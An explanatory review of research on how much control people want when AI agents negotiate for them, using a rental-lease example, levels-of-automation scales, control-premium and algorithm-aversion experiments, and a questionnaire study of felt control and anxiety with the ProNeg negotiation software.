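# Human preference for control versus full automation in AI-mediated negotiation

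## Who decides what when software negotiates

A negotiation is a joint decision by parties who want partly different things, such as a buyer and a seller, or a tenant and a landlord. People have long let others bargain for them, and they can now hand the job to software. A negotiation agent is a program that makes, answers or accepts offers on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. A negotiation support system only analyses offers and gives advice, while the person makes every move.

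Delegating a negotiation to software can produce better deals for both sides and save time, money, stress and mental effort, according to *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017). The paper adds that many people avoid negotiating altogether, out of fear or lack of skill. But a principal who delegates no longer chooses every offer, and may not even choose the final terms. How people weigh that loss of control against the benefits depends a good deal on which decisions they are giving up.

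### The decisions inside a negotiation

Suppose a landlord advertises a flat at $1,600 a month, on a two-year lease starting on 1 September. A prospective tenant would prefer a one-year lease, because she may change jobs, and a start on 1 October, when her present lease ends.

She first has to decide how much each of these things matters to her. Suppose a two-year lease is as bad for her as paying another $80 a month, and a September start as bad as another $50. The advertised terms then cost her the equivalent of $1,730 a month. She also needs to set her reservation value, the worst deal she would still accept. She has a second flat on offer, which she rates as good as this one at $1,550 for one year from October, so $1,550 is her limit. Her surplus is how much better a deal is for her than no deal. A rent of $1,520 for one year from October gives her a surplus of $30 a month. A rent of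 $1,480 for two years from October is equivalent to $1,560, so she would do better to walk away even though the rent is lower.

She also needs a plan for making concessions: where to open, and whether to give way on the date before the length of the lease. *A Survey of Decision Support Mechanisms for Negotiation* (Aydoğan and Jonker, 2023) reduces the economic side of the bargaining that follows to a few recurring choices: what to offer and when, whether to accept, and whether to leave without an agreement. Finally, she decides whether to commit, here by signing the lease.

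The tenant can keep or give up control at each of these points. She can spell out her priorities or let software infer them, though the second option may require her to share more personal data. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) reports that consumer agents in general work better the more personal data people give them, from emails to bank accounts. She can set the limit herself or accept an estimate. She can let an agent handle every message and still decide herself whether to sign.

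Mistakes in the early decisions carry through to the later ones. An agent told only to get the lowest rent would take the $1,480 deal and leave her worse off than if she had made no deal. Giving an agent the right instructions is also hard. Baarslag and colleagues note that people often struggle to put their preferences into words, and that the same outcome can look attractive or unattractive depending on whether they see it as a gain or a loss. Whether people will accept a deal also depends on how it came about, which a list of priorities leaves out.

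### Five ways to divide the decisions

Now hold the tenant's priorities and her limit fixed, and change only who does the rest.

| Arrangement | What the tenant decides | What she sees | What she can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating alone | Everything | Every message | Her own offers, until the landlord accepts |
| Advice only | Every offer and reply, and the signature | Every message, plus the software's analysis | The same; she can also ignore the advice |
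| Approval of every offer | Whether each drafted move goes out, and in what form | Every move before the landlord sees it | Any draft, but not an approved offer that the landlord has accepted |
| Full delegation with a veto option | The instructions, then yes or no to the finished deal | The finished deal, and the exchange if the agent shows it | The deal, but not what the agent disclosed on the way |
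| Full delegation without a veto option | The instructions | The deal after it binds her | Nothing, unless the lease or the law lets her cancel |

When the tenant negotiates alone, she opens at $1,400 for one year from October. The landlord counters with $1,500 for two years from October. She has to work out herself that this offer amounts to $1,580 for her, $30 over her limit. She may well accept anyway, because $100 off the advertised rent feels like a success or because she wants an awkward conversation to end.

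A support system does the arithmetic for the tenant and might suggest a reply of $1,490 for one year, but she sends the reply herself. Aydoğan and Jonker distinguish passive support, which users have to request, from active support, which the system gives unprompted. They expect active support to work better, though they found that systems that suggest offers were still rare.

If she must approve every offer, the arrangement is semi-automated negotiation, which engineers often call human-in-the-loop. The agent drafts the $1,490 reply and sends it once she agrees. She keeps nearly all formal control, since she can rewrite or block any draft. But the software now proposes each offer, and the bargaining stops whenever she is busy, which a landlord with a second applicant may not tolerate.

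In full delegation, the agent makes offers and commits the principal without her approving each step. A veto option lets her refuse the finished agreement. Suppose the agent returns with a rent of $1,520 for one year from October, and she has a day to decide. The veto protects her against a deal worse than her limit, if she recognises it as one, but it protects her much less against a mediocre deal. She cannot tell from the result whether a better bargainer would have got $1,480 on the same terms, and if she refuses, she loses the $30 by which the offer beats her limit. Refusing also doesn't put her back where she started, because the landlord has learned how far her agent would go and may have found someone else.

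Without the veto, the outcome depends entirely on her instructions. Suppose she forgot to mention that she might change jobs, so the agent assigns no cost to the second year of the lease. It would then value a two-year lease at $1,480 as a surplus of $70 a month and accept. By her real priorities, she has lost $10 a month, which she finds out when she reads the lease.

### Levels of automation, and where they fall short

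Engineers have described such divisions of labour for decades. The best-known scale, which has ten levels, comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. At level one, the person does everything. At the next three levels, the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level five, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level seven, the computer acts first and the person is less and less entitled to a report afterwards, until at level ten the computer acts without regard to the person.

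The rent example fits this scale up to a point. Approving every offer is level five, a veto with a deadline resembles level six, and full delegation without a veto is level seven or above. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the idea by splitting a task into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. For the tenant, these would be collecting the rents of similar flats, valuing the landlord's offer, choosing a reply, and sending it.

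More recent scales rank agents by the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists five such roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action still has low autonomy. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) drew on the older scale to build an adviser, a coach and a delegate for the bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent*.

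A single scale of autonomy fits negotiation badly. Baarslag and colleagues divide autonomy into three dimensions: self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help; self-directedness, the freedom to choose the means; and support for interdependence, the ability to work with other members of a team and be influenced by them. Programs that place a bid in the last second of an eBay auction need no human help but follow a fixed rule. The agents that researchers enter in an annual negotiation competition form their own judgements about an opponent, but are given their preferences. A support system works closely with its user and decides almost nothing. Each of these programs leads on a different dimension, so it is hard to say which has the most autonomy.

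The ten-level scale does not capture how often an agent asks its principal about her preferences. An agent with full power to sign could ask many such questions, while one that needs approval for every offer could ask none. To see when a question is worthwhile, suppose the landlord offers the tenant's agent two leases, both from October, at $1,470 a month for two years or $1,520 a month for one. The agent does not know whether a second year is as bad for her as an extra $20 a month or an extra $80, and treats the two as equally likely. On average, the longer lease is then equivalent to $1,520 a month, the same as the shorter one, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. If it asks her, it can take the longer lease when the answer is $20, which is equivalent to $1,490, and the shorter one when the answer is $80. The average falls to $1,505, so the question is worth $15 a month, and the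 agent should ask it if the interruption would bother her less than paying that amount. Baarslag and colleagues propose deciding when to ask with this kind of calculation, which weighs the expected value of information against "user bother".

A right of veto is less useful in bargaining than in controlling an underwater mechanical arm. An operator can often stop the arm and move it back, but a tenant's offer reveals information as soon as the landlord reads it, even if the tenant later vetoes the deal.

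Specialists also doubt that the scales predict much about how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the operators of complex industrial processes, report that such models have been of little use in predicting performance there. The scales are still modestly useful for describing a system, but for a negotiation, a list of the decisions and who makes each one gives a fuller description.

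### Control, trust and anxiety

Such a list describes instrumental control, the means of influence that a system actually gives its user. Experienced control, which earlier studies call perceived control, is how much influence the user feels they had. Either can be high while the other is low. A tenant who approves thirty drafts without reading them has a great deal of instrumental control but may feel uninvolved. Another, who only gave instructions, may feel that the deal is entirely her own work if the agent made the offers she would have made.

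Satisfaction with the process is also distinct from satisfaction with the outcome. Aydoğan and Jonker cite an experiment by Gettinger and colleagues in which negotiators who had software to help with the behavioural side of bargaining were more satisfied with the outcome than others, but less satisfied with the process.

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something while knowing that it could go badly. In negotiation, it applies to at least two things, a person's own agent and the other side's. To trust her own agent, the tenant must believe that it bargains competently, works for her and not for the company that sells it, and will not reveal her $1,550 limit. To trust the landlord's agent, she must believe what it tells her, for instance that another applicant has offered $1,580, and that the landlord will honour what it agrees. She may trust her own agent completely and still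 want to approve every offer because she suspects that the other agent will trick it. A survey question about trust in "AI negotiation" cannot distinguish her from a tenant who doubts her own agent.

Baarslag and colleagues count user trust among the three main obstacles to the spread of negotiation agents. Their suggested remedies include autonomy that the user can adjust and guarantees about the worst possible outcome. For example, a hard limit could stop the tenant's agent from signing anything worse than $1,550 by her own figures.

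System anxiety is unease about using a particular system, which researchers measure by questionnaire. It differs from the dread of haggling that makes people want an agent. Delegation might relieve that dread but cause system anxiety, as when a tenant no longer worries about what to say to the landlord but worries about what the software is saying.

### From fixed rules to language models

Research on computer support for negotiation goes back to the 1960s, and work on programs that negotiate by themselves to the early 1980s. For most of that time, the programs needed a formal description of the bargaining, with a list of issues, a score for each possible outcome, and a protocol for exchanging offers. Few ordinary users could write one. Real-world trading programs mostly followed simple rules that a programmer had set in advance. In 2017, Baarslag and colleagues judged that truly autonomous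 negotiators were rare outside the laboratory and could not yet handle even the renewal of a mobile phone contract.

Language models removed much of that preparation, since a principal can now brief an agent in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that the AI company ran for 69 of its employees. Its model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Agents built on the model then posted listings, haggled in plain language without a set protocol, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Nobody could intervene, and no agent went back to its principal for approval. The employees then met to exchange the goods. Participants rated the deals on a seven-point scale, and their ratings averaged about the midpoint, which meant fair to both parties.

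Here, volunteers from an AI company delegated fully to their agents, with no option to veto a deal, and the goods had a median price of $12. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, the sort of error he would have caught by checking the deal before it was final. Anthropic says the set-up does not reflect how it thinks agents should operate in the real world.

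Companies are moving towards negotiations with larger stakes. In October 2026, Elon Musk announced work on "Hagglebot", an agent to bargain for businesses, according to the Chinese technology report *马斯克要让AI帮企业“砍价”* (IT之家, 2026). The report describes a digital purchasing negotiator that works from a budget, acceptable prices and terms set by the business. Musk had not explained how it would bargain or which transactions it could handle.

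Because agents can take a sale from interview to agreement, the tenant must choose among all five arrangements. Few experiments have examined how much control people want when they are actually negotiating, why they want it, and what they give up in money, time and peace of mind to have it. Much of the evidence on why people hold on to decisions comes from other kinds of task, and some of it may not apply when someone is bargaining back.

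## What people give up to keep a decision in their own hands

A tenant may turn down an AI agent that would get her a better lease than she could get herself. She may value making the decision for its own sake, or doubt that the agent bargains as well as its makers claim. Even if she thinks it bargains well, she may doubt that it bargains for the terms she wants or acts in her interest. Or she may have to justify the result to someone else, such as a partner who will share the flat and would not like a program to have chosen it.

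People who refuse to let an AI agent decide for them may doubt its skill, or they may simply like to decide. A better track record might persuade them in the first case but not in the second. The refusal alone doesn't show which reason applies, so economists and psychologists have designed experiments to separate the two, mostly with quizzes, forecasts and gambles.

### Four reasons for the same refusal

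One inequality can hold all four reasons. A person should delegate if

*agent's expected result + effort saved − expected loss from misread wishes > own expected result + value of control*

Doubts about skill lower the first term, and doubts about whether the agent knows or serves her wishes raise the third. The value of control includes both the satisfaction of deciding and avoiding the discomfort of answering for someone else's choice.

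Suppose the tenant expects a surplus of $30 a month if she bargains for herself. Using an agent would save her effort worth $5 a month. She sees a 10% chance that the agent will overlook how much she minds a two-year lease, which would cost her $80 a month, so her expected loss is $8 a month. If she places no value on control itself, she should accept any agent that she expects to get her a surplus above $33 a month before subtracting that loss.

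Suppose that deciding for herself is worth $20 a month to her. She will turn down an agent that would bring her $50 a month, even though delegating would leave her $17 better off in money and effort. An experimenter could measure this by offering her a series of agents, each slightly better than the last, until she accepts one. She will switch at $53, which is $20 more than the $33 at which she would break even on money and effort. That $20 is her control premium, the most she would give up to keep the decision.

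This only works if nothing else has moved her switching point, and each of the other reasons could have moved it just as far.

| The tenant's situation | Agent's advertised surplus at which she switches |
|---|---|
| No special reason to refuse | $33 |
| Values deciding for herself at $20 | $53 |
| Believes the agent will earn $20 less than advertised | $53 |
| Puts the chance of a misread wish at 35%, an expected loss of $28 | $53 |
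| Would pay $20 to avoid explaining a program's choice to her partner | $53 |

Overconfidence has the same effect. A tenant who expects to win a $50 surplus by herself, but would really win $30, also holds out until $53. To isolate the taste for control, an experimenter must either measure people's beliefs or use a task where those beliefs cannot matter.

### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also estimated everyone's chances of answering correctly. Based on those estimates, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they had cared only about money, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of the expected earnings from the bets.

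An earlier draft, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the procedure and covers 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware. In the three main versions of the experiment, each participant looked at every question for 15 seconds and stated the chance that she, or her partner, would get it right. She learned about the bets only afterwards. She then made ten choices between a bet that paid $20 if she answered one of her questions correctly and a bet that paid $20 if her partner answered one of his correctly, with her estimates on the screen.

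This design makes the two bets equal in most respects. Everyone took the quiz whichever bet they chose, so betting on the partner saved no effort. Both bets paid $20, so the partner could not misread what the participant wanted, and participants should have picked the likelier bet whatever their attitude to risk. A participant who gave herself a 40% chance of winning and her partner 45%, but still bet on herself, gave up five percentage points of a chance at $20, worth $1 on average.

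With accurate beliefs and no preference for control, participants would have bet on themselves half the time. In the main versions, they did so 59.9% of the time, while the chances they stated justified 56.3%. About two thirds of the excess therefore came from overconfidence and a third from a preference for control. Another 22 participants chose without stating any chances, and they bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Owens and colleagues suspect that seeing the percentages discourages people from making a choice that plainly loses money. The difference between the groups was only borderline significant, but it matters for delegation outside the laboratory, where people rarely see the odds.

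Participants' preference for control mostly affected close calls. When the two chances of winning differed by more than 20 percentage points, they almost always took the better bet. Of the 84 people whose choices the researchers could analyse individually, 69 behaved as if they put a fixed dollar value on control. By the stricter of two estimates, that value was zero for 45 of them, while 18 would pay an average of $3.02 to keep control and six would pay to avoid it. Almost none of them therefore valued control at close to the average premium of $0.62.

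Participants may have avoided their partners' bets because they knew so little about their partners. The researchers tested this by giving some participants more information, such as the partner's score on an earlier quiz. When the researchers pooled all choices, the premium almost disappeared in the group with the most information, but the average price per person was highest in that group. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show how much of the premium came from unease about an unknown partner.

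A preference for control can distort how people report their beliefs. A common way to reward honest estimates is to let people win a prize either through their own performance or through a random draw. Someone who likes control will prefer to rely on her own performance, and will overstate her chances of success to avoid the draw. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* finds that this distortion is sizeable and that much of what looks like overconfidence is deliberate overstatement. Owens and colleagues used a method of this kind and acknowledge that it probably makes their estimate of the control premium too low.

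### Putting a price on the right to decide

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed a task that rules out overconfidence. A principal has the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it, and she can pass that right to an agent who would prefer a different project. Effort costs money and directly sets the project's chance of success, so skill doesn't affect the outcome.

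The principal names the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the right to decide. She doesn't have to guess how hard the agent will work, because she gives up the right only if the agent meets her condition. At that level of effort, keeping the right and giving it up are equally attractive to her, and each is a gamble with known odds. Later, she puts a cash value on each gamble, with no decision right at stake.

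Suppose a participant is indifferent between keeping the right to decide and delegating it. Each option leaves her facing a gamble. When she values the gambles on their own, without the right at stake, she puts the one from keeping the right at $10 and the one from delegating at $12. The right itself must then be worth $2 to her. Her attitude to risk cannot explain the difference, since it affects both cash values. Bartling and colleagues found that the large majority of their participants valued decision rights beyond the practical benefit.

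The agent in this experiment has interests of its own, so it resembles a hired negotiator more closely than a quiz partner does. But unlike anyone hiring a negotiator, the principal knows exactly what she would get at each level of the agent's effort.

In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp used a newer method to measure how much people value choosing when the choice brings them no practical benefit. Most people valued choosing, but a substantial minority were averse to it. A designer who gives every user the same approval step would therefore please the first group and burden the second. The second group may well be larger in negotiation, because many people avoid bargaining altogether.

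### A little control over an algorithm

In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf gave participants a menu on which the payment for ceding control to an algorithm changed from line to line. The line at which a person switches between keeping control and ceding it measures algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. This reluctance could come from a dislike of giving up control or from doubt about the algorithm, so the researchers ran the menu both with and without information about the algorithm's accuracy. The information made people more willing to rely on the algorithm at some payments, so doubt about its skill explained part of their reluctance.

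The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion predate today's language models and used a simple statistical formula. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use forecasts from a model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When they had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, 76% did, and when they could overrule ten of the 20, 73% did.

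A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust a model's forecasts. Of those who could change nothing, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust its forecasts by up to ten points, 71% with a limit of five, and 68% with a limit of two. People did not use all the freedom they had; those with a two-point limit who chose the model moved its forecasts by 1.33 points on average. The groups that could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors and earned more than the group that could not, because more of their members used the model.

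Moving a forecast by two points can hardly change the expected result when the model's typical error is 17.5 points, so people may have wanted control for its own sake, even a token amount. But the right to adjust may also change what people believe about the algorithm. In a third experiment, participants who could adjust the forecasts were more likely to think that the model forecast better than they did. Some may also have hoped to correct the model's worst mistakes. These experiments show that a small amount of control makes people much more willing to use an algorithm, but they don't measure how much people would give up for that control.

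Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. Their 280 participants knew that the model was off by 80 bicycles on average. Among those who had to accept its predictions unchanged, 51.1% chose to use the model, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles. Showing some participants graphs of how each factor affected the prediction had no significant effect on how many chose the model. Participants' adjustments did not always make the predictions worse. The model was usually more accurate than the participants, but 68 of them did better than it, and 67 of those had seen its predictions.

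People also preferred control when the software was a partner rather than a forecaster. In one experiment in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a game of preparing and delivering dishes with an AI partner. They tried a partner whose behaviour they could set, one with fixed settings and one with hidden settings. Across all the kitchen layouts in the game, participants made most of their choices in favour of the partner they could control, which they also judged more predictable and more effective. As with the forecasts, people thought better of the software when they had more control over it, so this preference is not purely for control itself either.

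### Handing over to a machine or to a person

If people refuse algorithms because they want to decide for themselves, they should refuse human agents too. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) tested this in two laboratory experiments with real payments, one about hiring and one about forecasting. The same participants could delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. They delegated too little to both, even when they knew the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The researchers conclude that a general preference for making one's own decisions may explain more of their reluctance to delegate than distrust of AI does.

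In *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) found in three studies that people would rather delegate to AI than to another person, especially when they stood to lose something. They link this to social risk, the extra discomfort of depending on another person. Explaining how the agent reached its decisions made people more willing to delegate to a human but not to an AI. This result and the weak effect of the graphs in the bicycle experiment suggest that explanations alone will not persuade many people to hand a decision to software.

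Survey evidence that people prefer human decision-makers does not necessarily contradict the delegation experiments. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, presented ten scenarios, most of them with serious risks, to representative samples in six countries. In every country, a strong majority preferred a human decision-maker to an algorithm. But respondents were saying who should decide, with no money at stake, and the human was someone else with relevant expertise. Participants in the delegation experiments were giving up their own decisions. A person could reasonably want a doctor to make a diagnosis and still prefer to delegate a forecast to a program rather than a stranger.

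The stakes and the alternatives seem to matter more than any fixed attitude to machines. The communication researcher Gabi Schaap reaches a similar view from experiments in which people chose between packages with different amounts of control and benefit. The trade-offs they made depended on the context, and a general aversion to algorithms did not explain them. A tenant who could use a human letting agent may therefore weigh software differently from one who would otherwise have to bargain alone.

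### Whose wishes, and whose fault

Most of these tasks have a right answer, such as a student's actual rank. People who delegate a choice between gambles also have to consider whether the agent will take as much risk as they would. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary from a Swiss economics institute, describes an experiment in which most people readily delegated such choices to an algorithm that maximised the average payoff. Noticeably fewer delegated to one designed to infer what they would have chosen themselves while avoiding obvious mistakes. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not the main reason for the difference. People may find a simple rule easier to trust than a program's guess about their preferences. If so, users could find it harder to accept an agent that tailors its bargaining to them, even when it serves them better.

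People are also poor judges of how well an agent has understood them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One version of the agent received only the instructions and another received only the 13 choices. Both predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. The agent with the instructions was right 71% of the time, and the agent with the choices was right 74% of the time. Two past choices were enough for an agent to match the accuracy of the one with the instructions.

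Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, and they picked the better one no more often than chance. People who underestimate how much they lose when an agent gets their wishes wrong will delegate too much, and an observer might conclude that they don't care about control. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) shows that someone who overestimates how closely an AI's choices match their own preferences can end up worse off than with no AI at all.

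Being accountable for the result can lead people to keep a decision or to delegate it. A manager who would be blamed for a bad contract may insist on approving it, but delegation can also distance a person from an unpleasant act. In the experiment in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and someone else. They could involve ChatGPT in the decision, which made the session much longer, and about 35% did so. Those who involved it gave significantly less. The paper presents this as a sign that delegation made selfishness easier, but people who already meant to give less may have been more likely to involve the AI.

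*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) also challenges the common view that people want humans to make moral decisions, with two experiments on 5,639 participants in total. A negotiator who has to press a struggling supplier for a discount might be glad to leave it to an agent because the decision carries moral weight. For such a negotiator, the value of control in the inequality can be negative.

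### When someone is bargaining back

Experimenters can tell people how good an agent is at answering quiz questions or forecasting students' test scores, or vary its advantage in steps, because the difficulty of the question and the student's score don't depend on who is answering or forecasting. In a negotiation, the other party can react to the agent. A landlord may concede less to an agent than to a person, or may bring in an agent of his own. So even if a tenant's agent has won an average surplus of $53 from other landlords, that is weak evidence about what it will win from this one.

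Control can also be worth money in a negotiation. If the tenant's agent cannot sign without her, she can ask for another day or send the agent back for better terms, and the landlord may improve his offer to get her signature. Researchers who treated her insistence on signing as purely a taste for control would overlook its use as a bargaining tactic.

These experiments also largely leave out the effort that delegating saves. The quiz participants answered their questions whichever bet they chose, and the people who chose the statistical model in the first forecasting experiment still had to enter their own forecasts. A tenant who dreads haggling might value avoiding it more than a lower rent. Laboratory premiums could therefore overstate how often people will insist on bargaining for themselves.

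The tenant's wishes are harder to account for. Ellis and Huang's participants struggled to describe their tastes even in lotteries, where only money was at stake. A lease has several terms, and the tenant may change her mind about them when she sees what the landlord will accept. Neither she nor an experimenter can easily estimate the expected loss from misread wishes, and without that estimate her switching point does not reveal her control premium.

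Group games come closer to negotiation because each player's result depends on the others. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, discusses an experiment in which a group had to reach a shared goal or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when their members chose or programmed an agent to play for them. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, most participants said they would rather play the game themselves. The review suggests this may be because the agents helped the group as a whole but left some members with much less than others. Members who expected to end up with less could therefore refuse to delegate even if they placed no value on control.

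Participants in a study by Zhu and colleagues actually bargained, and they preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them. The researchers interpret this preference as a control premium. But they deliberately did not tell participants how well the AI bargained, so those who kept control may have doubted its skill.

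## Perceived control, anxiety and trust in questionnaire experiments

Paying a control premium shows that people value making a decision themselves, but it doesn't show how they would feel if someone else made it. A tenant whose AI agent is bargaining with her landlord might worry about what it has offered, or she might not think about it at all. To learn how people feel about delegating, researchers have let them use negotiating software and then asked how much influence they had, how nervous the software made them and whether they trusted it.

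The software in these experiments followed simple rules and predates language models, and the participants were students with no real contract at stake. But the students used programs built for bargaining, unlike the people who bet on quiz answers or adjusted forecasts.

### Why losing control could cause anxiety

Writing about stress in 1973, the psychologist James Averill distinguished three kinds of control over unpleasant events. Behavioural control is the power to act on the event, which a tenant has if she can tell her agent to concede more slowly. Decisional control is the power to choose among courses of action, which she has if she can refuse the lease the agent brings back. Cognitive control comes from how a person understands the event. The tenant has it if she can make sense of what is happening, for instance because she knows why the agent has just offered $1,490. An agent can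 take away one kind of control and leave her the others.

In *The Impacts of the Relation between Users and Software Agents*, Yu (2016) describes two explanations for why people want control. The first is that people want it when they face something stressful, because it helps them cope. The second is that people need to feel effective whatever the circumstances.

The two accounts lead to different predictions about delegation. If people want control only for protection, the tenant should relax once she is sure her agent cannot sign anything worse than $1,550 by her own figures. If she needs to feel effective, even a good lease may leave her uneasy or dissatisfied, because she had no part in getting it.

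In *E-Negotiation Systems*, Yang (2007) applied this psychology to negotiation software. Earlier studies had linked anxiety about computers to people's beliefs about whether they control what happens to them. Yang therefore expected people who felt less control over a negotiation system to be more anxious about using it. Yang also compared software that only gives advice to a facilitator in a dispute, who leaves the decisions to the two sides, and a fully automated agent to an arbitrator, who decides for them.

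Giving people control does not guarantee that they will feel it. Yu cites experiments by the psychologist Martin Seligman in which people who had spent a long time in a situation they could not influence still felt helpless after moving to one they could control. People can also feel in charge of things they cannot influence. An easy task may produce little feeling of control because it does not hold people's interest. Designers therefore cannot assume that adding a button will make users feel more in control, and have to ask them.

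### When the agent is a person

Principals can feel a loss of control even when no software is involved. In two of the four studies in *Value from Control* (2020), researchers randomly assigned people to play a principal or an agent in a negotiation. The agents felt more in control than the principals. The more control people felt, the more subjective value they got from the negotiation, meaning the value they saw in it for themselves, apart from the terms of the deal.

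The other two studies deliberately raised principals' feelings of control, which changed how they valued the negotiation. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feeling itself has an effect.

These results are a useful benchmark for software. A tenant who is less happy with a lease that a program negotiated than with one she negotiated herself might have felt the same about a human letting agent. To show that the software caused her dissatisfaction, an experimenter would need to give some participants a human agent and others a program. Neither Yang nor Yu did this, so their results on delegation to software cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of delegating.

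### One program with three degrees of automation

Yang recruited 130 students and analysed the answers of the 112 (56 pairs) who completed the experiment. In each pair, one student represented a company buying turbochargers (an engine part) and the other represented the seller. They had to agree on price, quantity, warranty and delivery date. Each student had a confidential table showing how many points each possible term was worth to their company. A whole contract could be worth up to 100 points, and students could not accept one worth fewer than 44.

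Half the pairs had a low-conflict version of the task. The buyer cared most about quantity and delivery, and the seller about price and warranty, so both could do well by trading concessions. In the high-conflict version, both cared most about price and quantity, and a gain for one side meant a nearly equal loss for the other.

Each pair of students used one of three versions of a program called ProNeg, all of which let them message each other. One version, a negotiation support system, calculated how many points an offer was worth and suggested three contracts that might suit both sides, but the students made, accepted and rejected all offers themselves.

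The other two versions were negotiation agents. The fixed agent opened with the contract worth the full 100 points to its own side, then conceded gradually until one agent accepted the other's offer. Its user could watch the offers go back and forth. The adjustable agent also bargained by itself, but its user could switch it between conceding quickly and slowly, and could revise an estimate of what the other side wanted. The user did not approve each offer.

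Afterwards, the students rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Eight of the statements in the final analysis measured felt control. Some were about understanding, such as "It was easy for me to visualize the way in which ProNeg works." Others were about decisions and actions, such as "ProNeg allowed me to devise my own strategies to complete my negotiation task." Four more measured system anxiety, meaning whether using the program made people nervous, uneasy, tense or uncertain.

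| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Support system | Fixed agent | Adjustable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control, all statements | 5.22 | 4.16 | 4.61 |
| Felt control over decisions and actions | 5.17 | 3.79 | 4.48 |
| Felt understanding of the system | 5.38 | 5.26 | 5.00 |
| System anxiety | 2.43 | 2.68 | 3.03 |
| Satisfaction with the deal and one's own performance | 5.35 | 4.25 | 5.11 |

The students felt most in control with the support system and least with the fixed agent. The difference came almost entirely from the statements about decisions and actions. Students thought they understood all three versions about equally well, perhaps because Yang trained them beforehand and most were studying computing. The adjustable agent scored between the other two, but its lead over the fixed agent could have been due to chance. Letting people change an agent's tactics therefore restored at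 most part of the sense of control they had when they made the offers themselves.

Deals were no worse when students had less control. The two sides' combined score averaged 114 or 115 points with each version. Yet students with the fixed agent were less satisfied with the deal and with their own performance. This fits the idea that people need to feel effective, since the fixed agent protected their interests equally well. But one of the four statements was about satisfaction with their performance as a negotiator, which is an odd thing to ask someone whose agent made every offer.

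Full automation did not reliably save time either. In the low-conflict pairs, the fixed agents took 55 minutes on average to reach a deal, compared with 29 minutes for students using the support system. The agents wasted the early rounds on extreme offers that the other side would never accept.

### Where the anxiety came from

As Yang had predicted, students who felt less in control were more anxious (coefficient −0.468, a moderately strong relationship). In a related analysis, the same research group found no evidence that people's usual decision-making style changed the systems' effects.

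The overall difference in anxiety between the systems was not statistically significant, although students were significantly more anxious with the adjustable agent than with the support system. Average anxiety was below the midpoint of the scale for every system.

A lack of felt control does not fully explain which system made people most anxious. In a rough calculation from Yang's figures, each one-point decrease in felt control was associated with about 0.45 points more anxiety across all the students. On that basis, anxiety should have been 0.48 points higher with the fixed agent than with the support system, and 0.28 points higher with the adjustable agent. The actual increases were 0.26 and 0.61, so the adjustable agent made people more anxious than the fixed agent, even though it left them feeling more in control.

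The gap between the two agents may be due to chance. If it is real, the extra settings may have worried the students. Yang notes that the adjustable agent was harder to understand, and the students had almost no experience of negotiation software. Unlike someone with a fixed agent, a tenant who can switch her agent between "tough" and "soft" has to decide when to do so, and can blame herself if the landlord walks away.

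The type of negotiation had a larger effect on anxiety than the type of software. Average anxiety was 2.28 in the low-conflict pairs and 3.14 in the high-conflict pairs, a highly significant difference. Yet the questionnaire statements were only about ProNeg, and each system was the same in both kinds of pair. Students probably attributed some of their nervousness about the bargaining to the program. A questionnaire on system anxiety therefore cannot cleanly separate anxiety about an agent from the anxiety about bargaining that the agent is supposed to relieve.

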